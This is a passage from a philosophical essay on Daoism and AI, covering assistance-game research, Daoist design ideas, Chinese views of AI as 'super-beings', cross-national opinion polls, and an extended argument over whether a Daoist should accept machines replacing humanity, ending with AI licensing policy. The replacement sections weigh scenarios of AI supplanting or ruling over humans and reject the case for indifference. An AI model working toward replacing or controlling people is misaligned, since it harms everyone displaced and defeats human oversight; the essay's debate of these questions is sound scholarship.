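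Russell's proposal has moved somewhat beyond theory. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes an assistant that helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing which house the player has in mind. There are more than 10^400 possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high and, after the player broke a single block, removed the rest of the extra height. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the usual way of training chatbots discourages them from asking what the user meant.

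The assistant, though, is uncertain only about which house the player wants, not about whether the player wants one. The designers awarded a point for each correct block and took one away for each wrong block, so the assistant cannot account for a player who would rather dig a pond or sit and look at the view. D'Ambrosio's claim that AI is itself an ethic holds up well here, because a machine can be uncertain only about questions its designers thought of.

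Russell also differs from D'Ambrosio in wanting humility from machines rather than from people. He intends this humility to keep people in control of systems of any level of intelligence, and he hopes to prove that such systems will benefit them. D'Ambrosio would presumably see that hope as an example of what he is criticising.

### Not building it, or using it modestly

D'Ambrosio mentions the campaign to pause the development of powerful AI, but he only advises people to adopt these systems less hastily, think about what they do, and decide where they want them. He thinks the old gardener fears becoming mechanical himself, and may simply like carrying water, but isn't rejecting technology.

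This advice is probably enough for films and court sentences. A sentencing program has no effect until a judge acts on it, so a sceptical judge is a real safeguard. The advice is weaker for a system that acts by itself. If a company lets an AI agent run its computers overnight, a loophole can cause damage before anyone has had a chance to question the output. One company's restraint also doesn't protect it from a careless competitor.

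Doubts about coding values don't justify a ban on their own, either. Laws and school rules also leave things out, and we keep them because we can usually notice the harm and amend them. Anyone who opposes building powerful AI because of loopholes also has to show that a missed loophole could do enormous harm and that nobody could repair it afterwards. D'Ambrosio touches on the first point but doesn't argue for the second. A reader who accepts both has a reason to oppose building such systems, even if she would use them modestly. Together with these two points, his premises support a stronger conclusion than the one he draws.

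### Daoists on their phones

Zhu and colleagues studied what a Daoist attitude might mean for designers. They focused on reflection, or making sense of one's own life, which step counters and mood diaries are meant to encourage. Between March and July 2025 they interviewed 18 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eleven were priests, and twelve lived in Singapore. The researchers asked about technology in general, and the interviewees brought up AI and tracking devices themselves.

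They drew three themes from the answers. *Stillness* means quieting the mind and holding less tightly to roles and labels. *Resonance* means listening to the body and watching a situation without rushing to judge it. *Emergence* means adjusting to circumstances and letting an understanding form over time. One priest called his phone a distraction full of nonsense calls, but said it was good if people used it properly. Another participant thought that screen-time reports make people focus on the number instead of the person and her situation, which is similar to D'Ambrosio's complaint about models.

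Zhu and colleagues turned these themes into design ideas, which they didn't build or test. A tracker could erase its records at regular intervals, so that its owner has to interpret her own week. An app could prompt her to describe what she feels in her body before what she thinks, or show a bad month as an ambiguous image instead of a falling line. The interviews show how some committed Daoists think about reflection, but not whether an office worker would feel calmer with a step counter that erases its records, and someone with a heart condition would want to keep those records.

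Some of the suggestions also conflict with the attitude behind them. Zhu and colleagues praise a lamp that predicts its owner's listening habits and changes its shape and colour to match, and they want AI that captures emotions closely tied to the user's daily life. A device like that hides the numbers from its owner, but it has to collect even more of them, and it still reflects a wish to predict her.

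### The true person goes to school

In *Alternative AI Philosophy*, Xie (2026), an education researcher at the University of Minnesota, proposes Daoism as a way of thinking about AI in schools, drawing only on texts and concepts. The argument centres on the *zhenren*, or "true person", the *Zhuangzi*'s name for someone who has fully realised the way. Xie's true person learns by first-hand effort and neither worships AI nor is terrified of it.

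The argument rests on self-cultivation, the Daoist training of body and mind through practices such as meditation and breath control. Because nobody can meditate for someone else, Xie infers that students can't hand their thinking to a machine either, and that AI should be like the alchemist's furnace, which assists the work without doing it. The comparison fits learning to write an essay, where the student's effort is the purpose, but it fits formatting the bibliography less well, and Xie offers no way to tell the two kinds of task apart. The trials that compared chatbots giving hints with chatbots giving answers would help a teacher more.

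Xie also classifies the habit of leaving one's thinking to AI as forced action, the opposite of non-action. But a pupil who lets a chatbot write her homework isn't forcing anything, because she is doing what comes most easily. Xie's objection must be that ease is a poor guide, which is true but needs a different argument.

Xie's boldest step concerns AI systems whose workings even their developers can't fully explain. The way also lies beyond analysis, so Xie recommends accepting the limits of understanding and keeping some reverence for what nobody can fully know. D'Ambrosio also doubts that anyone can make these systems fully transparent, but he responds by asking where people should use them. The difference matters in schools such as those in Houston, where, Xie notes, the district used an algorithm to evaluate its teachers. Reverence for such a program would mostly benefit the district,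 because a teacher who gets a bad score needs somebody to explain it or withdraw it.

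## Immortals and other beings: reasons for accepting AI

Some writers who draw on the Daoist classics, or on the religion that grew up around them, are much calmer about AI than D'Ambrosio or the gardener. Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, has tried to explain why. From late 2017 her centre held workshops for Chinese philosophers and AI scientists, and in 2020 she edited a book that came out of them, with chapters by 17 thinkers. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's press release for the book, outlines her explanation, and her essay for Noema gives it in more detail.

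### Bing Song's three reasons

Bing Song asked why the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence had caused much less panic in China than in the West. She thinks one reason is that none of China's three main traditions places humans above all other beings. The *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order. People who never believed that humans were at the top have less to lose if a machine outdoes them. Daoists have also told stories for centuries about immortals with powers far beyond ours, so she writes that AI "could be just another form of super-being".

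The stories show that people can imagine living beside stronger beings, but they don't show that doing so is safe. The immortals are usually former humans who have given up ordinary ambitions, and many live on remote mountains, whereas companies build AI and sell it to as many people as they can. Daoists were also wary of some spirits. Ni (2020) mentions in *Reimagining Daoist Alchemy, Decolonizing Transhumanism* that alchemists performed rites to keep evil spirits away.

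Bing Song also uses the same premise to reach her cautious conclusion that AI is not "natural" and people should sometimes hold it back. The two conclusions are compatible, since people can accept that AI exists and still restrict it. But the premise does little to settle how far they should restrict it.

Another of her reasons is that Chinese thinkers regard change and uncertainty as normal. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, whose version of the gardener's story Heisenberg used, on the lesson of the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." Robin Wang, who wrote about "dim knowing", argues similarly in her chapter of the book. According to *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* (2024), she thinks Daoism can support the development of AI because unpredictability and change dominate every aspect of life anyway.

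Expecting change is different from welcoming it. A farmer beside the Yellow River builds dykes because he expects floods. A ban on a technology would be a change too, so the premise gives no reason to side with a company that wants to release a model over a government that wants to stop it. It does refute the argument that something must be wrong because nobody has lived with it before.

Bing Song's third reason is that all three traditions tell people to begin by reforming themselves. She writes that humans may be the crux of the problem, and that they can't create morally sound AI unless they are ethically responsible. The book's English edition, *Intelligence and wisdom* (2021), likewise presents the risks of new technology as an opportunity for introspection. This is sensible advice but an odd reason for calm, because she thinks people still have to overcome a zero-sum view of competition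 and a craving for wealth, and companies aren't waiting for that to happen. If good AI requires better people, her argument supports alarm, or at least a delay.

Some philosophers are calm about AI because they doubt that machines will ever surpass people, not because they accept stronger beings. Robin Wang, for example, thinks AI will never compete with humans because humans are more than information and data. This was easier to believe in 2020 than it is now. Philosophers who were calm for that reason should be reconsidering, unless they were also ready to live among super-beings.

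Not everyone in the group was calm. The 2020 book opens with a chapter by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang called "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble". Bing Song says that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after the elderly threaten the family ties at the centre of their ethics.

### AI among the myriad things

Bing Song's lecture at the University of Tokyo, *Ideas for a Changing World* (2025), gives AI a more definite place. In her slides, she classifies AI systems as *wu*, "things", a word that also covers people, animals, stones and tools. She calls AI systems "active" *wu* because they can learn, store memories and make decisions, so that humans and AI shape each other. The eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai said that all things are his companions, and Song extends this companionship to AI systems. People already have a duty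 not to waste things wantonly. One slide includes the question "Will humans love us back?" and a post from hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia in 2015.

If AI is a *wu* (a thing), it no longer matters much that AI isn't "natural", because a manufactured object is as much a thing as a mountain is. The introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, excerpted by Urbanomic, asks whether a machine belongs among the "ten thousand things" that share in the way, or breaks the continuity between heaven, earth and humans. It leaves the question open, while Bing Song's slides count AI among the things.

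But tigers, floods and crossbows are also *wu*, or things. Lu Jun relies on a phrase from chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi* about mastering things without being mastered by them, which uses the same word and suggests keeping some distance from them. Zhang Zai was a Confucian, and in the passage on the slide he calls heaven his father, earth his mother and all people his brothers and sisters before he calls things his companions. A follower of his would have a reason to be considerate to a chatbot, but probably a stronger reason to help a person who had lost their job to it.

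### Digital celestials

Gai Fei's chapter in the 2020 book draws on popular Daoist religion, which teaches that people can turn themselves into celestial beings who never die, don't eat or drink, have escaped the limits of the body and are at one with the way. Gai points out that people now imagine powerful AI in similar terms. If technology could turn human consciousness into data, it might live forever in the data stream. Daoists might then need a new class of celestial being, which she calls "The Digital Celestials". She wants to show that the religion has room for them, and also warns about AI's effects on jobs, well-being and relationships.

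*Machine Decision Is Not Final*, excerpted on Big Think, reports another argument from Gai, about materials. Daoist adepts who wanted to live forever gave up eating plants and swallowed crystals and metals because these last longer, hoping to acquire a metallic body. If some of the tradition's most dedicated members were trying to stop being made of flesh, then Daoism has no fixed preference for the organic, and nobody can reject AI as un-Daoist just because it runs on silicon.

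According to Ni's history of alchemy, eating metals was the outer alchemists' method, not the inner alchemists' as the excerpt says. Outer alchemists, whose documented history goes back to the second century BCE, refined minerals and metals into elixirs that were supposed to make people immortal. Inner alchemists, who appeared around the eighth century CE, looked for the ingredients inside their own bodies and worked on them with techniques such as breathing and meditation.

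The mix-up matters because inner alchemy became the more popular branch. Ni explains this partly by cost, since its practitioners didn't have to buy expensive ingredients. They also avoided poisoning themselves with elixirs, which historians blame for the deaths of several emperors of the Tang dynasty (618–907). So although some Daoists did try to replace flesh with metal, most of their successors returned to working with the body.

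The alchemists' theory supports Gai's argument better than their diet does. They believed that everything consists of *qi*, an energy that is neither matter nor spirit and is more condensed in some things than in others. A stone, a liver and a silicon chip would then differ only in degree. But the alchemists wanted to return to the original unity from which they thought the cosmos had unfolded, through moral practice as well as medicine and meditation. They weren't trying to produce a new kind of being. Copying someone's mind into a data centre would do nothing to bring about that return, and a language model was never a person who could attempt it. Gai's argument therefore supports accepting humans who transform themselves more than it supports accepting machines that humans build, and it doesn't settle whether it would be bad if either replaced ordinary people.

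Qian Xuesen, the scientist who founded China's missile and space programme, expressed a similar idea in a 1996 letter. He predicted that humans and computers would eventually merge into superhumans whose senses reached from atoms to the cosmos. "They are the immortals," he wrote. Ni compares him to Western transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits. But Qian thought science would first need new foundations, which he hoped to find in ancient Chinese thought.

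Chinese fantasy writers have been less optimistic about immortals. Ni describes the novel *Immortality Cultivation 40K*, in which the most advanced cultivators of immortality govern a galactic empire. They exploit everyone below them, including a huge population who can't cultivate at all, and broadcast an annual fight to entertain and frighten their subjects. A rival federation tries to regulate human enhancement. People who grew up with such stories may be used to super-beings, but they have also learned to ask who controls those beings.

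### What the surveys show

Bing Song starts with philosophers, but she also writes about "the Chinese" in general, and opinion polls do show a large difference between Chinese and American attitudes to AI. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online survey of about a thousand people in each of five countries, found that 54 per cent of Chinese respondents embraced the growing use of AI and 10 per cent rejected it, compared with 17 and 49 per cent in the United States. In the same survey, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents and 32 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 83 per cent of people in China were excited about AI.

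Excitement is different from calm, however, and the person in chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi* who rests in the way and ignores praise and blame would be unlikely to get excited about a new app. Low nervousness would be better evidence for Bing Song's explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University that uses Ipsos data, puts nervousness in China below 50 per cent in 2025. But the surveys mostly cover products, jobs and everyday use, while Song was trying to explain why people in China worry less about human survival. Someone can like a translation app and still fear what a much more powerful system might do.

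Enthusiasm for AI in other countries is a problem for the Daoist explanation. In Brazil, where few people have read the *Zhuangzi*, 35 per cent of people embrace AI, 24 per cent reject it, and 67 per cent trust it. Ipsos found that 76 per cent of Indonesians and 79 per cent of Indians were excited about AI, though the Indians were also nervous. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports that people in developing countries generally trust AI more than people in developed ones. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes a shared pessimism in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. The wariness of rich Western countries may need explaining at least as much as the enthusiasm of the Chinese.

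South Korea shares much of China's religious and philosophical heritage, including the *Book of Changes*. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. According to *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions*, this caused considerable anxiety and fear among Koreans. In China, more than 280 million people watched the match, and there followed an enthusiasm for AI that the investor Kai-Fu Lee called a "fever". Some of the difference may be because the losing champion was Korean. But by 2026 Ipsos found that 74 per cent of South Koreans were excited about AI, and their traditions can't have changed much in ten years.

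There is also little sign that East Asian traditions in general make people want AI companions. In a survey that Stanford HAI cites, more than 20 per cent of people in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates were extremely excited about using AI for companionship, but very few in Japan were. Buddhism has had much more influence than Daoism in Japan, so the result is stronger evidence against the broad version of Bing Song's explanation than against the Daoist part.

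Economic growth explains many of these results better. People who have seen technology and living standards rise together have some reason to expect this to continue. This explanation fits China, India and Indonesia, as well as South Korea and Singapore, which are rich now but were poor within living memory. It fits Brazil less well, because its economy has grown slowly for much of the past forty years.

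Experience with AI helps to explain the level of trust in it in Brazil. Edelman found that 61 per cent of employees in Brazil and 60 per cent in China used AI at work at least weekly, against 37 or 38 per cent in Germany, Britain and the United States. In all of these countries except China, trust in AI was 36 to 45 percentage points higher among people whom it had helped to understand complex ideas than among people who had noticed no effect. Enthusiasts may use AI more and notice more benefits, so the cause could run in either direction. Use at work also can't explain why trust in AI is 20 points lower in Brazil than in China, since employees in both countries use it about equally.

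Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) attributes Chinese enthusiasm to AI's place in everyday life there, starting in childhood. If childhood were decisive, older people in China should be warier, but Edelman found that 86 per cent of Chinese respondents aged 55 and over trusted AI, almost the same as the 88 per cent of those under 35. In Britain the figures were 18 and 59 per cent. The cause of Chinese trust therefore seems to affect all ages, which is consistent with the influence of an old tradition, but also with that of a government that promotes AI to everybody.

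The Chinese government promotes AI. It has declared that China will become a leading AI power by 2030, and when President Xi Jinping gave his New Year speech in 2018, two books about AI stood on the shelves behind him. It is hard to tell from the polls how well such messages work. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, but didn't ask this in China. It did ask about company bosses in general, whom 83 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted on the subject, compared with 27 per cent of Americans. High trust in AI may therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to trust in general, or to tell pollsters that one does. When Ipsos worded the question differently, 79 per cent of people in China agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the region.

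Growth and experience explain more of these figures than Daoism does. Daoism could still account for part of the gap between China and Brazil, but so could the government, and none of these polls can separate the two. A pollster could ask Chinese respondents whether they practise Daoism or read its classics, then compare those who do with those who don't among people of similar age, income and AI use. Taiwan would also be a useful comparison, because many people there take part in Daoist rituals and live under a very different government.

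### Who benefits from the explanation

In *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, the editors warn that arguments for an inherent sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy "can easily serve national business interests and bolster geopolitical aspirations". They cite Bing Song as one of those who explain why China supposedly doesn't fear AI, and note that early followers of the schools she relies on often condemned machines. They also doubt that worry about technology is especially Western or Eastern, and compare the *Zhuangzi*'s warning with a nineteenth-century German critic's charge that early photography was blasphemous.

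An argument can serve somebody's interests and still be true. Bing Song's essay does more than promote AI, since it says that people should sometimes suppress it, but a company that quotes her on super-beings can easily leave that out. American companies could also use the explanation. Semafor suggests that the difference in public trust could be critical in the fight for technological domination, and a lobbyist in Washington could cite Chinese trust in AI to argue that safety rules are a handicap.

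The idea that Chinese people are calm about AI is most likely to harm those who are worried about it. In Edelman's survey, 36 per cent of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. If a warehouse worker in Chengdu objects to the algorithm that sets her shifts, her manager shouldn't be able to reply that fear of AI is a Western habit.

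## Whether Daoists should mind if humans are replaced

People who grew up with stories of immortals may be ready to live beside beings more capable than themselves. A future in which only the machines remain is harder to face calmly. Yet several famous passages in the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi* seem to imply that a wise person could watch humanity disappear without much regret.

### Straw dogs

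Chapter 5 of the *Daodejing* begins by saying that heaven and earth are not *ren* and treat all things as straw dogs. *Ren* is the humaneness that Confucians prized above other virtues. *#5 On Disenchantment*, by inkandspace, quotes both Lin Yutang's translation, "unkind", and Edmund Ryden's milder "not benevolent".

A straw dog was a figure that people used at sacrifices. In chapter 14 of the *Zhuangzi*, the music master Jin says that people wrapped it in embroidered cloth before the ceremony, then trod on it and burned it for fuel afterwards. On this reading, humans too are honoured for a time, and then heaven has no more use for them. According to markwillwrite's *Straw Dogs*, Wang Bi instead took "straw" to mean all plants and "dogs" to mean all animals, so heaven would treat people much as it treats grass and cattle.

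Neither reading requires heaven to think people are worthless. A judge, for example, can favour neither side in a lawsuit and still think the case matters. Public Seminar's *For M.J., my friend* criticises an older English version in which heaven and earth regard everything as insignificant.

The next line is more useful to someone arguing for indifference, because the sage isn't *ren* either and treats the people as straw dogs, which makes heaven's attitude a model for a person. Taken alone, the line could suit a ruler who thought his subjects expendable. But chapter 27 says that the sage is good at saving people and so abandons nobody. That is consistent with chapter 5 if the straw dogs line means that the sage should have no favourites, but not if it means that he should let people perish.

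### Loaches, apes and a rat's liver

Chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* uses animals to support the equality of things. In one dialogue, Wang Ni says that a man who sleeps in the damp wakes up with a sore back, but a loach doesn't. A man in a treetop trembles, but an ape doesn't. Deer eat grass, owls like mice, and fish dive out of sight when they see a woman whom men find beautiful. Wang Ni asks which of these creatures knows the right place to live, the right food or true beauty, and says he couldn't tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the chapter as saying that only living creatures make such judgements, not nature itself.

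Chapter 6 applies a similar idea to death. Four men become friends because they agree that life and death are a single body. One of them, Ziyu, falls ill and becomes so bent that his shoulders rise above his head. He wonders if the creator will turn his left arm into a rooster, and says he would then keep watch over the night. Then Zilai lies dying while his wife and children wail. A friend shoos them away and asks Zilai whether he will next become a rat's liver or a bug's arm.

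Zilai isn't offended. He says that if metal leapt up while a smith was casting it and insisted on becoming a Moye, a legendary sword, the smith would think it very inauspicious. The creator would think the same of a man who has once had a human form and shouts that he will be "nothing but a man". Zilai expects to fall asleep and wake up as something else. Eno, who translated the chapter, thinks the creator is probably a literary device rather than a god anyone worshipped.

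### The argument for indifference

The following argument is a reconstruction from these passages, because neither book discusses the end of the human species, let alone machines replacing it.

1. Human form is one temporary shape among a great many.
2. Neither heaven nor any neutral standpoint prefers one of these shapes to another.
3. A person who understands this doesn't resent losing his own human form.
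4. What is true of one person's form is also true of the species.
5. If machines replaced humans, that would be one more change of shape.

It follows that a person who understood all this would not resent machines replacing humans. The first three premises have good support in the texts. Chapter 6 says that people have happened to take on human shape, and that this shape will go through ten thousand more changes. Anyone who admires Zilai but rejects this conclusion would also have to explain why a man can accept his own death calmly but should be upset that the species will end.

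Chinese authors who write about AI and human survival don't draw this conclusion. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolution and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live in harmony. Sherman Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, warns that the race to build general-purpose AI neglects safety. Wang and Zhang appeal to the traditional principle of following nature, but they pair it with putting people first. Pengbo Liu comes closer to the *Zhuangzi*'s treatment of death in *Chinese philosophy's case against preserving the dead using AI*. Liu applies the book's ideas about change to chatbots that imitate dead people, and argues that these chatbots should help mourners stop depending on them. On that view, preserving someone as a machine may be a way of refusing change.

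The view that humans don't rank above everything else can also be used to argue for protecting them. Bing Song denies that any of China's main traditions puts humans above everything else, but she still wants people to restrain AI. *Posthumanism and Cross-species Becoming in Zhuang Zi* presents Daoism as a promising answer to the environmental crisis, which would mean protecting more living things without ceasing to care about humans.

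### Whether machines would be our next shape

The fifth premise is doubtful because, in chapter 6, the thing that dies becomes the new thing. Ziyu's own arm turns into the rooster. If factories made machines out of sand and copper while the human population dwindled, human bodies would turn into soil and grass, as they always have, not into machines. AI systems do learn from human writing, but that doesn't make them humans in a new shape, any more than learning from a teacher turns a pupil into the teacher.

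The premise might hold under a different account of survival. Many scholars read the rooster and the rat's liver as metaphors, but Longenecker argues in *On Becoming a Rooster* that the dying men literally survive, or at least that one aspect of them does. He relies on conventionalism, the view that a person's survival depends partly on people's attitudes. Suppose a machine on earth takes someone apart and a machine on the moon builds an exact duplicate. One community regards this as a quick way to travel, and another regards it as death. According to conventionalists, each community is right about its own members.

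Longenecker doesn't discuss AI, but if his account were extended to it, people who sincerely saw the machines as their own continuation might survive as machines. Replacement would still be a catastrophe for everyone else. If 300 people in a town of 1,000 had this attitude, they would change shape and the other 700 would die. Longenecker also insists that attitudes can't alter physical facts. If the machines felt nothing, people's serenity about being replaced wouldn't change that.

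### From one man to the species

Zilai speaks only for himself, and his children and friends outlive him. The fourth premise extends his attitude to a case in which no people are left. Robbert Zandbergen, a philosopher at the University of Macau, considers a similar case in *A Sonogram of the Dark Side of the Dao* (2022). The paper compares Daoism with antinatalism, the view that people should stop having children so that humanity gradually dies out. Antinatalism's best-known defender, David Benatar, argues that being born is always a net harm.

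Zandbergen denies that the two views are equivalent, but he thinks they share a suspicion of human consciousness, which he describes as an awareness that divides up the world, forms desires and inflates the importance of whoever has it. In his account, Daoist sages undo this by returning to the way, and the texts leave open the possibility of a cosmos without human consciousness. He cites a passage in chapter 6 in which Confucius describes men who see life as a swollen growth and death as its bursting. He also cites a line from the *Huainanzi* that ice is better once it melts, and would have been better still if it had never frozen.

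These lines don't show that the sage's return leads to extinction. Chapter 7 describes such a return. After Liezi discovers that he has learned nothing, he goes home for three years, cooks for his wife and feeds the pigs as if they were guests. He gives up his preferences and goes back to being an uncarved block, but he is still alive and the household work continues.

Even if Zandbergen is right, his argument supports at most an empty world, not one populated by machine successors. He says nobody can force the return, just as nobody can make a man relax by holding a gun to his head. He also objects to consciousness because it is driven by purposes and keeps collecting knowledge. Developers build AI systems to pursue objectives and train them on enormous amounts of data, so a world full of these systems would have the same fault, perhaps to a greater degree.

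### Accepting a death and causing one

Ziyu says he doesn't resent his illness because nothing has ever prevailed over heaven. One of the themes Liu (2022) distinguishes in *Death in the Zhuangzi* is that people have to accept death because it is a natural and inevitable part of cosmic change. Replacement by machines isn't inevitable in this sense, because people could decide not to build the machines. A Daoist could therefore accept death and still object to replacement, just as a doctor can advise a dying patient to accept death and still object to someone poisoning him.

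A defender of indifference might reply that the *Zhuangzi* blurs the line between what heaven does and what people do. Chapter 6 asks how anyone can know that what he calls heaven's work isn't human. In chapter 3, a man meets a military commander with only one foot and asks whether heaven or man was responsible. The commander says it was heaven. Many readers assume he lost the foot as a legal punishment, and if so, he is treating something other people did to him as part of his fate.

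But the commander has already lost his foot, and his calm doesn't excuse whoever cut it off. The same chapter opens with advice to stay clear of the jailer's knife so as to live out one's full span. His calm is consistent with that advice, because the advice is about avoiding the kind of injury he has already suffered.

Chapter 6 makes a similar distinction between what a sufferer may think and what his friends should do. At the end of the chapter, after ten days of rain, a man named Ziyu guesses that his friend Zisang is in trouble and takes him some food. Zisang, hungry and barely able to sing, concludes that his poverty must be fate. He may be right to see it that way, but his friend should still bring him food.

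*New Visions*, a collection on Daoism, offers another reason not to equate nature with whatever happens to people. In it, Kohn (2017) reports that Agnė Budriūnaitė includes under "nature" both the order of things and each person's own tendencies. A wish to go on living, and to have grandchildren who do, would then be as natural as dying. Trying to stop engineers from building a successor to humans would also be as natural as building one.

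If replacement really were unavoidable, none of this would help, and Zilai's attitude might be the best one. But people can easily call something unavoidable while it still depends on what they do, and anyone who believes them will stop trying to prevent it.

### The metal that wants to be a sword

Zilai's comparison can be used against people who want to build successors. In it, the metal demands to become the most famous sword it has heard of instead of letting the smith decide. A plan to turn humanity into something faster and more powerful resembles this demand. If human form is only one shape among many, so is the form of a superintelligent machine, and it is odd to give up attachment to human form only to insist on the machine's.

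This application is an inference, and one problem with it is that Zilai himself uses the metal to criticise people who insist on staying human. A campaign to preserve the human species forever, no matter what it takes, would fall under his criticism more directly than an AI laboratory does. The comparison counts against both, but not against a person who declines to build a replacement, because she demands nothing from the smith. She may expect humans to disappear one day and still see no reason to bring that about.

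The laboratory could answer that heaven is the smith, using it as a hammer to reshape the metal. But anyone could defend any action this way, including smashing the laboratory's computers. It would be more modest for the laboratory to admit that its engineers chose the shape themselves.

### Natural spans and well-meaning friends

Chapter 6, which contains Zilai's death, opens with the claim that the height of wisdom is to live out the years heaven allots and not die halfway. Eno lists self-preservation as a major theme of the book, alongside the idea that people shouldn't cling to life or fear death. These themes are in tension, and a later passage in chapter 6 says that the sage finds both early death and old age good. Perhaps the most sensible way to combine them is to look after one's life while it lasts and not resent its end.

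The natural span of a species is harder to determine. By a common estimate, mammal species last about a million years on average. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so if humans died out now, they would have lasted less than a third of that time. But an average isn't a span allotted by heaven, and many species disappear sooner without anyone causing it. The argument is more secure for individuals. If machines replaced humans within a few decades by killing them, billions of people would die before their time, whereas perhaps nobody would if the replacement happened because people had fewer children.

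Some humans might also survive in comfort under machines that made all the decisions. In chapter 3 of the Zhuangzi, a marsh pheasant must walk ten paces for every sip and a hundred for a long drink, but it still wouldn't want to live in a cage, even if it were treated like a king.

Chapter 7 ends with the death of Hundun, a story about people who mean well. His two friends, the gods of the southern and northern seas, whose names Eno translates as Swift and Sudden, want to repay his hospitality. They have noticed that all men have seven openings and Hundun has none, so they bore one in him each day, and the seventh kills him.

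Swift and Sudden never ask whether Hundun wants to see or hear. They compare him with people and treat the difference as a defect, though he has been an excellent host without any openings. Someone who sees people as slow, forgetful computers and wants to fix them may be making the same mistake. The story applies especially well to gradual improvement, because Hundun's friends could have pointed to real progress on the fourth or fifth day, before he died on the seventh.

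The Hundun story applies less closely to a company that builds machines and leaves people's bodies alone. It also doesn't prove that every improvement is fatal, because a person with a blocked ear may well want a doctor to open it. Swift and Sudden still failed by their own standard, since they wanted to thank Hundun, though an indifferent reader could say that he merely turned into something else.

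### Whether machines would be better than us

The *Zhuangzi* gives no support to people who would welcome machine successors because they expect the machines to be more intelligent. If Wang Ni can't say whether a loach or an ape knows the right place to live, he also can't say that being better at mathematics makes a machine's way of life better than a human's. Lu Jun uses the equality of things to argue for fair algorithms, but the same idea also rules out a cosmic ranking of beings by intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inner chapters endorse no judgment from the perspective of the cosmos as a whole, so nobody can appeal to one to show that humans should be replaced.

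The same idea implies that humans can't claim the universe favors them, but they don't need that claim to mind being replaced. Wang Ni never tells the loach that its liking for mud is a prejudice it should overcome. The loach can prefer mud without believing that apes should live there too. Likewise, people can prefer a world with people in it without believing that heaven shares their preference. So the second premise, that no shape is better than another from a neutral standpoint, doesn't show that creatures should stop caring about their own shape.

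Another story in chapter 2 suggests what someone with a wider view should do about such preferences. A keeper tells his monkeys that they will get three nuts in the morning and four in the evening, and they are furious. He offers them four in the morning and three in the evening instead, and they are delighted. The total is seven either way, so the keeper has no reason of his own to choose between the plans, and he gives the monkeys the one they like instead of trying to correct them.

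A person who really saw no difference between a world of humans and a world of machines would be in the keeper's position. She would lose nothing by letting humans have the world they prefer, and since most of them would rather not be replaced, she should leave them where they are. Machines that nobody has built yet have no preferences for her to consider. If machines already existed and cared about their future, her answer might become more complicated, because she would have two groups to satisfy.

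## What non-action asks of governments

The keeper in the *Zhuangzi* can give his monkeys whichever plan they prefer because he gains nothing from the other. Governments are rarely so detached about AI, since they want growth, tax revenue and military strength from it. Much of the *Daodejing* is advice to such rulers, and it recommends that they govern by non-action.

Chapters 57, 80 and 64 are the most relevant to AI policy, but they suggest different approaches. Suppose a legislature is considering a licence for powerful AI. A company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation couldn't release it until a public agency had tested and approved it.

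### Tools, tricks and decrees

Chapter 57 tells the ruler to take control of the world by not undertaking anything. In the translation D'Ambrosio uses, more prohibitions make the people poorer, and more conspicuous laws bring more bandits and robbers. An opponent of the licence could rely on these lines alone. Under the licence, companies might train models just below the limit, and an honest firm would wait months for approval while a dishonest one lied about its computers.

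But the same passage also blames technology. The state falls into darkness when people have many sharp instruments, and "strange things" keep appearing when they use many clever techniques. A powerful AI model is about as sharp an instrument as anyone has made, so a supporter of the licence can quote chapter 57 too.

The wording of the line about laws is also uncertain. The standard text has *faling*, "laws and decrees", but the Guodian bamboo slips have *fawu*, which an early commentary attributed to Heshang Gong explains as fine goods. On that reading, thieves multiply because there is more to steal. The line would then be a reason for a company to guard its models well, but it wouldn't be an argument against requiring a licence.

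The chapter's remedy is for the ruler to change first. The sage says that he is without desires and the people become simple by themselves. The idea seems to be that people pursue clever techniques because their rulers reward the results. A government that took this seriously would give up its own technological ambitions. For example, it would stop subsidising national AI champions, setting adoption targets and ordering autonomous weapons. It might still need to require licences, because companies also build AI for private customers. But it would look foolish if one ministry paid companies to build AI faster while another required them to get permission first.

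A defence minister would object that rival states will keep racing to develop AI. He could cite the opening line of chapter 57 of the Daodejing, which allows ingenuity in war but calls for uprightness in government. Applying this exception to AI is dangerous, because a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's software can also find them in a hospital's.

### Whether non-action means laissez-faire

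Politicians who favour small government have long liked the *Daodejing*. Ronald Reagan quoted chapter 60, which compares governing a large state to cooking a small fish, in his 1988 State of the Union address. *Lao Tzu and the Chinese Case for Liberty* (2025), an essay on a British libertarian website, defends this reading. It translates non-action as "non-coercive action" and describes the *Daodejing*'s politics as libertarian in the deepest sense. It presents Laozi as representing a Chinese tradition opposed to the state that watches its citizens with drones and cameras.

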